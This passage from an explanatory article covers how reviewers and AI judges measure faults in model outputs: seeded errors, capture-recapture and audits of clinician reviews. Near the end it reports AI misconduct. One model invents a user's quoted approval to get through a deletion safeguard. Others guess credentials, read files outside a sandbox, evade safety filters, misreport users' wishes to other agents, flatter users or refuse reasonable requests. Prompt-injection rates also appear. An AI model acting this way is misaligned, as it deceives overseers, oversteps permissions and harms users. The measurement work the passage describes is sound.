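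A basic Rasch model gives each person one severity, so it cannot describe the invented seniors, whose log-odds of flagging are 1.39 higher than the juniors' on faulty answers but 0.95 lower on sound ones. *Rating the Raters* treats a poor fit like this as information about the raters, the items or the concept, and not as a reason to adjust the model. Here, the poor fit would be the first sign that the seniors differ from the juniors in ability.

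More flexible versions let raters differ in consistency as well as severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that even these usually assume a rater's severity doesn't change with what they are rating or how much they have already rated. A junior reviewer who becomes stricter with practice would violate that assumption.

These models describe a gap without explaining it. To find the cause, the team has to change one thing at a time, preferably for a randomly chosen half of each rank:

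| Possible cause | What to change or compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Give reviewers the relevant facts, such as the grant's rules | The juniors' d′ moves closer to the seniors' |
| Standards | Give reviewers a written scheme with examples | Thresholds become more alike and d′ hardly changes |
| Sense of what matters | Ask separately whether something is wrong and whether it would cause harm | The ranks agree on the first question but not the second |
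| Confidence to object | Ask privately how likely a fault is, as well as whether to flag it | Juniors suspect faults that they don't flag |
| Time | Give everyone the same minimum reading time | The gap shrinks |
| Familiarity with AI | Ask about AI use and attitudes beforehand | The gap shrinks between people with similar answers |

Several causes may act together, and a small change in the gap will be hard to detect with only a few seniors. If the team can run only one of these tests, supplying the facts is probably best, because the evidence is strongest for knowledge as a cause and a fact sheet would also improve the review.

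### When the mix of reviewers changes

A team may need to compare flag rates before it knows why its reviewers differ. Suppose it has two groups, one flagging 9.5% of answers and the other, with the lower threshold, flagging 14.6%. In the first round, the 9.5% group does 80% of the reviews. In the second round, it does only 20%:

> first round: 0.8 × 9.5% + 0.2 × 14.6% = 10.5%

> second round: 0.2 × 9.5% + 0.8 × 14.6% = 13.6%

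The flag rate has risen by about three points although the model has not changed. A change in the mix of reviewers can also hide a real improvement. If the developer halved the number of faulty answers between the rounds, the two groups' rates would fall to 7.25% and 12.0%. But the pooled rate would still rise from 10.5% to 11.0%, making the better model appear slightly worse.

Reweighting solves this by calculating each group's rate separately and combining the rates in fixed proportions. With equal weights, the unchanged model scores 12.1% in both rounds. The improved model scores 9.6% in the second round, so the improvement becomes visible. Weighting individual reviews can give the same result. In the first round, each review from the larger group counts as 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and each one from the smaller group as 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5.

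The large weights make the result less precise because they give a few people much more influence. If 20 reviewers split 16 to 4 and the analyst gives both groups equal weight, differences in reviewers' strictness add as much uncertainty as they would with about 13 equally weighted reviewers. Reweighting also fails if the groups themselves have changed, for example because the juniors in the second round received better training. Including some of the same outputs in both rounds would help reveal such a change.

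The team should choose the fixed mix before seeing the results, since a developer could otherwise pick whichever mix gives the lowest rate. The first round's mix is a natural choice for tracking changes. Reweighting to any fixed mix makes rounds comparable but does not remove the reviewers' errors, so the reweighted rate of 12.1% is still above the true fault rate of 10%.

Keeping the pooled rate steady isn't enough either. If the invented team moved from 80% juniors and 20% seniors to 20% juniors and 80% seniors, its pooled rate would barely change, from 9.6% to 9.7%, but the share of flags that are right would rise from 59% to 76%. Developers who read the flagged answers would waste much less time on false alarms.

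### Whether seniors' verdicts should count as the truth

Many studies score other reviewers against a senior person's answers. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), for example, used a senior linguist's labels for evaluative language in TED talks as the gold standard for both people and AI models. This method takes little work and gives every item one answer, but it treats the senior person as right by definition.

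In the invented example, a single senior misses a fifth of the faults. If the team treated that person's verdicts as the truth, a junior would appear to catch 42% of faults instead of 50%, because nearly a fifth of the senior's flags are false alarms and the junior rightly passes most of those answers. Any fault the junior caught but the senior missed would count as a false alarm by the junior, and the senior would appear perfect. A majority of five seniors would be a much better standard, catching 94% of faults if their mistakes were independent, but people with the same training may well miss some of the same faults.

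Senior judgement is most credible when it draws on evidence the reviewers didn't have. Long and colleagues used three consultants from outside the group of 15 doctors being studied, and these three could see surgical findings and follow-up records. But the researchers acknowledge that the diagnoses in those records may partly reflect specialists' opinions, which could have made the consultants among the 15 look more accurate than they were.

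Seniors deserve less deference on whether an output works for beginners. An expert can fill in a missing step without noticing the gap, so a junior who complains about it may be reporting a real problem. The residents who gave ChatGPT low marks for its sources may have been reporting such a problem. For similar reasons, Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for judgements that depend on detailed knowledge, but suggest near-experts for checking an AI judge meant to represent ordinary users.

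For the heating grant, a senior adviser should decide whether the deadline in an answer is correct, but people who have never applied can better judge whether they could follow the instructions. When the team relies on senior reviewers, it should give them the same seeded outputs as everyone else and publish their error rates.

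## Estimating the faults that reviewers miss

A flag rate includes only the faults that somebody noticed. About 3 of the 100 serious faults in the invented answers would be missed by all five junior reviewers, or more if the reviewers tended to miss the same ones, and a team can't work out how many from the number of flags alone. It can estimate the number by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers find, or by comparing what separate groups found. An AI judge can act as an extra reviewer in either method.

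### Making seeded outputs

Someone who knows the subject makes a seeded output by introducing a single fault into an answer that experts have checked. They might delete the 31 March deadline from a correct answer about the heating grant. They record what the fault is, where it is and why it matters. A second person then confirms that the fault is serious and that the edit left no traces, such as a later sentence about "this deadline". The team mixes the edited answers with real ones in the same format. It also adds answers that experts have confirmed to be sound, to measure specificity.

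*SciReview* (2026), a test of how well AI models review scientific writing, uses a similar procedure. Experts add errors to research texts and explain each one in writing. The rules exclude trivial mistakes that a reader could look up and changes that would make the text incoherent. The researchers sort the errors into two levels of difficulty by trying them on several models.

Reviewers should get credit only for identifying the planted fault. Someone who flags the heating-grant answer for its tone has not shown that they noticed the missing deadline, so the team needs their comment as well as their flag.

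The number of seeded outputs depends on how precisely the team wants to know its reviewers' sensitivity:

> standard error = √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of reviews of faulty seeded outputs]

Juniors have a sensitivity of 50%, so the standard error of the estimate is 10 percentage points with 25 such reviews, 5 points with 100 and 2.5 with 400. A hundred reviews are often enough to estimate an overall rate. If the team measured the juniors' sensitivity as 45%, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give a fault rate of 11.3% instead of 10%. If they measured it as 55%, the corrected rate would be 9.0%.

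The formula understates the standard error if the team reuses the same few faults. Suppose a junior's chance of noticing a fault varies from fault to fault, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If 20 juniors each review the same 10 planted faults, the standard error is about 7 points, compared with 3.5 points if the 200 reviews cover 200 different faults.

Too many planted faults can make people flag more readily, as happened in the contests on the medical labelling app. Adding five planted faults to a junior's 50 invented answers would raise the share of faulty answers from 10% to 18%. Giving 100 juniors one planted fault each is better because it raises the share to only about 12% and still provides 100 reviews of planted faults. This measures the average junior's sensitivity, but one planted fault per junior is too few to tell which juniors are good.

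### Why planted faults may be easier or harder to find

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used both planted and natural bugs. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier contractor had marked down for a clear problem. People found the planted bugs harder to catch than the natural ones.

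A person had already caught every natural bug in the comparison, so it doesn't show that planted faults are harder to find than natural ones in general. Suppose a set of outputs contains 30 easy faults, each of which a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. The reviewer's true sensitivity is 45%, and on average they find 24 easy faults and 3 hard ones. If the team then tests a second, equally good reviewer on those 27 faults, that reviewer will find 19.5 on average and appear to have a sensitivity of 72%.

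Planted faults can also be too easy to find. People can plant only the kinds of fault they think of, and reviewers are probably looking for the same kinds. A planted fault may also clash with the text around it. A team should therefore include some natural faults, preferably ones discovered outside the review, such as through a complaint from someone who missed the grant deadline.

### The planted-error tests of 2008 and 2026

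Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers. Over the course of the study, they sent all three to 607 peer reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Some reviewers attended a training session, some received a self-teaching package, and the rest had no training.

Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so training had only a slight effect. *Keep calm and carry on*, which discusses the study, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and that the number of errors found in the first had a standard deviation of 1.9. If everyone had been equally thorough, chance would have produced a standard deviation of no more than about 1.4, so some reviewers must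 have been considerably more thorough than others.

These reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors, but they may have passed a much smaller share of the bad papers. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of finding each of a paper's nine errors has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an AI answer had only one fault, the same reviewer would have just a 29% chance of finding it.

A reasonable objection to the low scores is that nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), their first report on the trial, Schroter and colleagues treated rejection as the right verdict on these papers, and a reviewer can justify rejection with one serious flaw. In a 2015 letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described doing this in another BMJ test, in which 300 people reviewed a paper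 with eight planted errors and nobody spotted more than five. She told the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked her to.

Early stopping probably explains part of the 2008 result, but it can't explain all of it, because the reviewers who rejected the papers found more errors than those who did not. If early stopping were the main cause, they should have listed fewer. The most commonly detected error was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected each paper identified it, compared with less than 40% of the others. The reviewers who did not reject the paper had no fatal flaw to stop at, so many of them had probably missed this error.

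In a 2026 medRxiv study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, Brian and colleagues gave the same three papers to 15 language models. The Polish news site GeekWeek reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors, GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Even the weakest model found more than half, according to the site. The study's figure for people is 27%, slightly below the 29% to 33% that the 2008 averages imply for major errors alone.

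The models might have seen the old papers in training, so the researchers also planted errors in 58 clinical trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training ended. Detection reached 99%, and the models had no internet access to look up the originals, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the high scores.

The gap between people and models still doesn't fairly measure their relative ability. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out to *Science* that a language model won't stop after finding the first serious flaw. The models could also apply modern standards for clinical trials that were not yet in general use in 2008. A fair test would have today's reviewers list every error and be paid for their time.

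The models reported problems in 14% to 29% of cases without planted errors. If an AI judge caught 96% of the faults in the invented answers and wrongly flagged 14% of the sound ones, only 43% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 29%, only 27% would be right. But some of the models' complaints about unedited papers may have been correct, since published papers contain natural errors. The most common complaint was that the results did not adequately support the conclusions. A team that wants to measure specificity therefore needs to check its "sound" outputs carefully, because an unedited output may still contain errors.

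High scores on planted errors also don't guarantee high scores on natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes SPOT, a 2025 test with 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No model then found more than about 21% of them. In the November 2026 study of contradictions between figures and text, six models found the known contradiction in 3.3% of their reviews. The tests differ in more than whether the errors were planted, however. Most of the six models were weaker than Claude Opus 5.5, and comparing a figure with text may be harder than checking a trial's methods. Clinical trials also follow strict rules, which makes departures easier to find. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but argues that the planted-error test has little in common with ordinary peer review in the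 life sciences.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many defects remain after people inspect a program.

Suppose one group of reviewers finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 of the faults are the same. The second group found 10 of the 20 faults that the first group had identified, which suggests a sensitivity of 50%. Its 15 faults are therefore about half of the total, so there should be 30:

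> estimated total = (faults found by group 1 × faults found by group 2) ÷ faults found by both

The groups found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults between them. The Lincoln-Petersen estimator gives a total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so they missed about five. Chapman's version, which adds one to each count to reduce bias in small samples, gives 29.5 with a standard error of 3.4. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 36, so the groups could have missed between zero and eleven faults.

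The team must remove false alarms before using the formula. Suppose two juniors each read all 1,000 invented answers and correctly flag 50 faulty ones, 25 of which they both flag. The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100 faulty answers, which is the true number. But each junior also raises 45 false alarms, about 2.25 of which they share. With the false alarms included, the formula would give 95 × 95 ÷ 27.25, or about 331 faulty answers.

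The formula also fails when some faults are harder to find than others. In the example with 30 easy and 30 hard faults, two groups with the same chances of finding them would each find 27 on average, and 19.5 of those would be found by both. The estimate is 27 × 27 ÷ 19.5, or about 37, but there are 60. The team would think it had missed about three faults when it had missed 25 or 26, nearly all of them hard ones. Both groups tend to find the easy faults, so their findings overlap a lot and the formula gives a total only slightly higher than the number they found.

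Specialisation has the opposite effect. If the second group were good at finding the 30 faults that the first found hard, and bad at finding the rest, the two groups would have only 4.8 faults in common, and the estimate would be 152. A team should therefore not use this formula to compare, say, benefits advisers who look for wrong facts with editors who look for confusing sentences.

Several estimators allow for differences in difficulty. The simplest is Chao's, which uses the faults that only one or two people found:

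> estimated total = faults found + [(reviewers − 1) ÷ reviewers] × (faults found by exactly one)² ÷ (2 × faults found by exactly two)

Many faults with only one finder suggest that many others had none. The table applies this to the same 60 invented faults:

| Invented reviewers | Faults found by anyone | Chao's estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 37 | 60 |
| 5 | 42 | 53 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

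Ten people are enough here because every hard fault has the same 10% chance of detection. In general, the estimate tends towards a minimum for the true total, which may be much higher. If nobody could see the 30 hard faults, the estimate would be close to 30 with any number of reviewers.

The jackknife is another estimator that lets the chance of detection vary between faults. In its simplest form, it adds almost one missed fault for every fault that only one person found. For five reviewers in the example, it gives 50. But it can overestimate the total, and analysts have to choose between several versions.

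Log-linear models can account for particular reviewers finding the same faults more often than expected by chance, perhaps because they trained together. These models need at least three reviewers. With three, the team can include a link between each pair, but must assume that all three have no further tendency to find, or miss, the same faults. The team can't test this assumption with the data, because the faults that all three missed are what it is trying to count.

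Latent-class and Rasch models assume a particular pattern in how hard faults are to find, such as two groups of faults or a bell curve. Two patterns can fit the data on found faults equally well but imply very different numbers of missed ones. An analyst should therefore report the estimates from several models and, if the reviewers have similar skills, treat the lowest estimate as a minimum.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs avoids these assumptions. After two juniors have read the 1,000 invented answers, about 837 have no flag, and 25 of these are faulty. If an expert panel thoroughly checked 200 of the 837, it would find about six faults on average. Finding six would give an estimate of 25 faults among all the unflagged answers, with a standard error of about 9. The method takes a lot of expert time when faults are rare, and it can't count faults that the panel also misses.

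### AI judges as further reviewers

An AI judge can search every output for faults that people missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise answers. It read a question and an answer, quoted parts of the answer and commented on possible problems. The researchers trained it mainly on code with planted bugs, so that the contractors who rated its comments knew what it was supposed to find.

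CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. The researchers think the contractors missed more bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because of gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The models' reviews also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could change or delete, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone, with fewer imaginary problems than in CriticGPT's reviews.

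In one experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever it flagged a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with its comments. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without AI comments, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

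This result shows that a second detector can find faults in answers that a person has passed. It doesn't show that CriticGPT made reviewers four times as good at finding faults. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which were probably worse than average, and some reviewers may have accepted a criticism that they would have rejected on reflection.

General-purpose models have since become strong reviewers without special training of this kind. None of the 15 models in the 2026 test of medical papers was specially trained for that task. Researchers also began to look for natural errors in finished work. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to search for mistakes in published, peer-reviewed AI papers.

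An AI judge may substitute well for people on some questions and poorly on others. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Rwandan study of 524 answers, found that the best AI judge matched clinicians on 4 of 11 criteria. A team should therefore test a judge separately on each kind of fault, because a good average could hide poor performance on one criterion.

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models as reviewers of professional analysis tasks written by a system. Two reviewers with backgrounds in finance examined 186 finance tasks. At least one of them flagged 15 tasks, and a second look confirmed substantive problems in 12. Two models then reviewed 50 tasks in each of four fields. In finance, they found every problem the experts had found. In energy and medicine, they flagged between two and four of the 50 tasks, and the researchers confirmed two problems in energy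 and none in medicine.

The finance result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the 50 tasks were typical, they contained only about three of the experts' confirmed problems, and a judge that finds half of all problems would still find all three one time in eight. The result also doesn't measure how many problems both the experts and the models missed. The unconfirmed flags show that adding detectors also creates more work for whoever has to check the flags.

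### How many human reviews to keep

AI judges are cheap enough to review everything, but their errors make the resulting flag rate unreliable. Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, offers a way to decide how many human reviews a team still needs. The AI judge reviews every output, and people review a random sample. The team then uses the sample to correct the judge's overall rate:

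> estimated rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge flags 14% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it flags 15% and people flag 10%. The judge's rate is five points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 answers is 14% minus five points, or 9%. Because the sample is random, the correction works on average even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge makes the estimate less precise.

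The saving in human reviews depends on R², the share of the variation in people's judgements that the judge's verdicts can predict. Rearranging Kim's equation gives:

> human reviews needed = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − R²)

Here N is the number of outputs that the AI judge reviews, and n* is the number of human reviews that would give the same precision without a judge. If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, a team needs 65 human reviews when the judge reviews 2,000 outputs, or 93 when it reviews 400. Even with unlimited AI reviews, the team would need 60, because the minimum is n* × (1 − R²).

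A judge can look impressive and still save little human work. The next table assumes that the judge reviews 10,000 invented answers, that people's verdicts are always correct, and that the team wants the precision of 1,000 human reviews:

| Invented AI judge | Faulty answers | R² | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a senior | 10% | 0.62 | 406 |
| Catches 96% of faults, wrongly flags 14% of sound answers | 10% | 0.35 | 673 |
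| As good as a junior | 10% | 0.21 | 805 |
| As good as a senior | 1% | 0.22 | 795 |

The judge that catches 96% of faults saves fewer human reviews than the one that catches 80%, because its false alarms make its verdicts less predictive of human verdicts. When faults are rare, even the judge that catches 80% saves only about a fifth of the human reviews.

Teams can save slightly more reviews by having people check a larger share of the outputs on which the judge is least reliable. Kim's example has 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews takes 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Kim compares this with a poor allocation that needs 195, but sampling both groups at the same rate would take only about 101. The largest saving over equal sampling in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%,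 when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%.

The team has to estimate R² from a pilot, and will schedule too few human reviews if that estimate is too high. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value. The method also treats people's judgements as correct, which is a more serious limitation. If juniors review the sample, the estimate will approach the juniors' flag rate, and the team would still have to correct that rate for their errors.

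### Faults that people and models both miss

Suppose the council moved the grant deadline last week, and neither the reviewers nor the AI judge knows. Answers with the old date will look correct to all of them. Suppose 40 of the 100 invented faults are of this kind. If the reviewers find 80% of the other 60 and the judge finds 90%, the reviewers find 48, the judge finds 54 and both find 43.2. Capture-recapture then estimates the total number of faults as 48 × 54 ÷ 43.2 = 60. The team would conclude that it had missed about one fault when it had missed about 41.

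Seeded outputs wouldn't help if the people who planted the faults were also unaware of the change. Adding more AI judges probably wouldn't help either, because models share many of their mistakes, which is why the panel of nine judges was worth about two independent ones.

Models may also share preferences. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports on a Harvard study by Gary King and Steven Worthington, which compared 134 human peer reviews with reviews by Claude Opus. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the AI review in every pair, while three former journal editors preferred it in 87% of the pairs they saw. The editors judged only ten randomly selected pairs, so the difference between their preferences and GPT-5.5's could be due to chance. But Li notes that other researchers have criticised the use of AI judges because AIs think alike. Li also doubts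 that the editors could assess the reviews' scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as the authors or reviewers had.

People who rely on a model can also come to miss the same faults it does. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 experiment in which 225 physicians read neurological intensive care cases with AI advice attached. When the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. A team that wants to use people and an AI judge as separate detectors should therefore record people's flags before showing them the judge's.

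To find faults that everyone misses, the team needs evidence that neither the reviewers nor the judge had. For code, the team can run the program. For the heating grant, it can compare the model's answers with the council's current rules. It can also ask the council which applications were rejected as late, then check what the model had told those applicants.

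## What a flag rate says about a model's behaviour

Suppose the invented team has corrected its flag rate for the juniors' known errors and has a fault rate of 10%. It now wants to report that the model gives seriously faulty answers 10% of the time. That is a claim about what happens when people use the model, but the team only studied 1,000 answers on a review screen. The claim needs four assumptions:

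- The reviewed answers represent the answers that users get.
- The definition of a flag matches the behaviour that the team describes.
- Reviewers can recognise the behaviour in what they see.
- The reviewers and the counting rule stay the same whenever the team compares two rates.

### How each assumption can fail

Suppose half of the invented questions were about grants with deadlines, and the model gave faulty answers to 18% of these and 2% of the others, or 10% overall. If only 5% of real users' questions are about such grants, the fault rate in use is 0.05 × 18% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.8%. The 10% figure is more than three times the rate in use, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

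The choice of situation can affect a flag rate far more than this. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on getting past a login page without a password, as the task required, the model tried to guess the login details in every trial. But across all the model's training tasks, an automated check found clear misuse of passwords and similar credentials in only 0.43% of attempts, and in a fixed group of older tasks it found none. The check counted only clear-cut cases, which may explain part of the gap, but few of the training tasks had a login page of this kind.

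A flag may also mean something different from the behaviour a headline describes. The harm definition covers a missing deadline whatever the reason for the omission, and it excludes a lie that cost nobody any money. The hypothetical 10% therefore wouldn't support a newspaper report that the model lies in 10% of its answers.

Some faults look like good behaviour unless the reviewer can check other records. Anthropic describes a case in which a safeguard required a user's explicit approval before Claude Fable 5.1 (the same model as Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards) could delete something. The model supplied a quotation approving the deletion that the user had never written. A reviewer who saw only that step would see what looked like a properly approved deletion.

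A model's measured rate can change when the test changes. The security company Gray Swan measures how often attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in material that it reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model, gives a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. The later card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8% for the same Opus 5, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks and tested the models with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the later test. This is half the old figure for Opus 5, but only about a fifth of Opus 5's rate on the same test. A change in the mix of junior and senior reviewers can distort a flag rate in the same way.

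### An audit of OpenAI's clinician review

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model, that changed how it responds to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the work. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the updated model with earlier ones. OpenAI also reports automated scores and estimates from live use:

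| Subject | Responses that clinicians reviewed | Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated score, August to October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in poor responses in live use since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

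The page opens by mentioning the 170 experts and a 65% to 80% fall in the same sentence, so a reader could easily think the experts measured that fall. The experts found falls of 39% to 52% when they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model. The 65% to 80% falls are estimates from live use, relative to the August version of GPT-5.

Language models produced the automated scores by grading responses to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats two of the three pairs of scores, with more decimal places, as measures of how often the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The main page instead describes them as compliance with "desired behaviors". These standards differ, because a reply that ignores someone's distress might contain nothing forbidden and still be far from what a clinician would want.

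The automated scores and the clinicians' results can't simply be combined. The October model scored 92% on the automated test, so it failed 8% of the time. If clinicians had also objected to 8% of its responses, a 39% fall would mean they had objected to about 13% of GPT-4o's. Yet the August GPT-5 failed the automated test 73% of the time. GPT-4o may have been much safer than the August model, but it seems more likely that the clinicians read different conversations or applied a different standard.

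OpenAI reports only the fall in the share of responses that clinicians considered undesired, not the share itself, so the result is hard to interpret. Suppose each model produced half of the 677 responses on psychosis and mania, and the judgements were independent. If clinicians objected to 60% of GPT-4o's responses, the 95% range for the fall would be about 28% to 48%. If they objected to only 10%, the range would run from a 64% fall to a 3% rise. The conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the share was probably high enough for the improvement to be real.

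The missing share also makes it hard to judge how well the clinicians agreed. They reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of responses, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. That agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the responses were undesired, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were.

OpenAI leaves out several other details that a reader would need:

- how many of the 170 clinicians rated responses, since some may only have written model answers or given advice
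- how many clinicians read each response, and how the company counted a response when they disagreed
- how it chose the conversations for the clinicians
- whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

The clinicians might have been able to tell the models apart even with the names hidden, because GPT-5 was noticeably less chatty than GPT-4o. Some clinicians may also have helped to write the standard they later applied. That would make their judgements consistent with OpenAI's idea of a good response, but less useful as an independent check on it.

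OpenAI warns that it selected test cases likely to produce bad responses, and that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimates from live use better reflect ordinary behaviour, but they too show only how much a rate fell, and they leave out any relevant conversations that an automated system fails to find.

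Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations judged fewer of the updated model's responses undesirable than GPT-4o's. Their ratings don't measure how often ChatGPT fails people in distress, or whether the people it talks to are better off.

### Updates in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains from May 2026 on tests in which danger emerges gradually. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Again, the starting rates are missing. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, which would cut unsafe responses by three-quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by an eighth.

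OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday problems as well as crises. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the test has 1,215 artificial conversations. For each one, two specialists independently wrote the criteria for a good answer and a third reviewed them, but GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers. Emergencies make up 28.3% of the conversations, and the researchers warn that the mix of topics doesn't match real use. A score on this test is therefore no closer than the 2025 figures to a rate for ordinary users.

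The clinicians' review is consistent with an outside evaluation that Transluce, a research organisation, published in August 2026. Transluce tested 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but still sometimes struggled with stories and role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Transluce also studied how the connections that most testers use differ from the apps that the public uses, because those differences could make a test unrepresentative even if every question came from a real user.

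### Reports that people volunteer

OpenAI's clinicians judged the responses they were given, whether or not anything was wrong. People who volunteer reports choose what to look at, and usually speak up only when something bothers them. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic collected feedback from staff and some outside users who had tried the model. Staff mentioned confident but unsupported claims, often followed by theatrical retractions, and a condescending tone. Outside users added that the model sometimes did less than they had asked.

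Such reports are good at revealing new faults because people use the model for their own work, over many messages, without a list of faults to look for. A reviewer who read only one answer could mark a claim as unsupported but would not see the later retraction.

The same freedom makes it impossible to calculate a rate. Suppose council staff use the invented model for 2,000 answers and send in 12 complaints, each about a different fault. If staff reported one fault in ten, there were 120 faults, a rate of 6%. If they reported half, there were 24, a rate of 1.2%. An email asking everyone to look out for missing deadlines would probably increase the number of complaints even if the model stayed the same.

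Complaints also don't show whether a model has become worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that one theme in user complaints was that the model refused too many reasonable requests, but in automated tests it did so about as often as its predecessor. The users may have been right that it refused too much, even if the problem wasn't new. With Opus 5, the tests supported the complaints about condescension.

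A volunteered report is most useful as the start of a proper count, because once someone has described a fault, others can look for it systematically. An outside partner of Anthropic noticed that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same on the same test.

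Automated monitoring can produce a rate because the number of responses checked is known. Anthropic runs a system that monitors its staff's use of new models, along with some test transcripts. It detected Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. This figure excludes any attempts the system missed, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that monitoring was less informative than usual because staff had used the model so little outside tests. Changes in frequency can also be hard to interpret. Fable 5.1 may have misrepresented users' wishes to other AI agents slightly more often than Mythos 5 did, but Anthropic notes that changes to its own safeguards and instructions could explain this.

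Users' reactions are another source of information. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood deteriorates and to check whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the request could have meant only certain cells. The user discovered the mistake only after running the macro and losing their data.

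The method still finds only some of the faults. Suppose users' moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those conversations contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Only about a tenth of all violations would be in the conversations the judges select. Users may leave happy after a model has flattered or deceived them, as those who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems users seemed not to have noticed, but the judges looked for them in conversations where the mood had already worsened.

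### Behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

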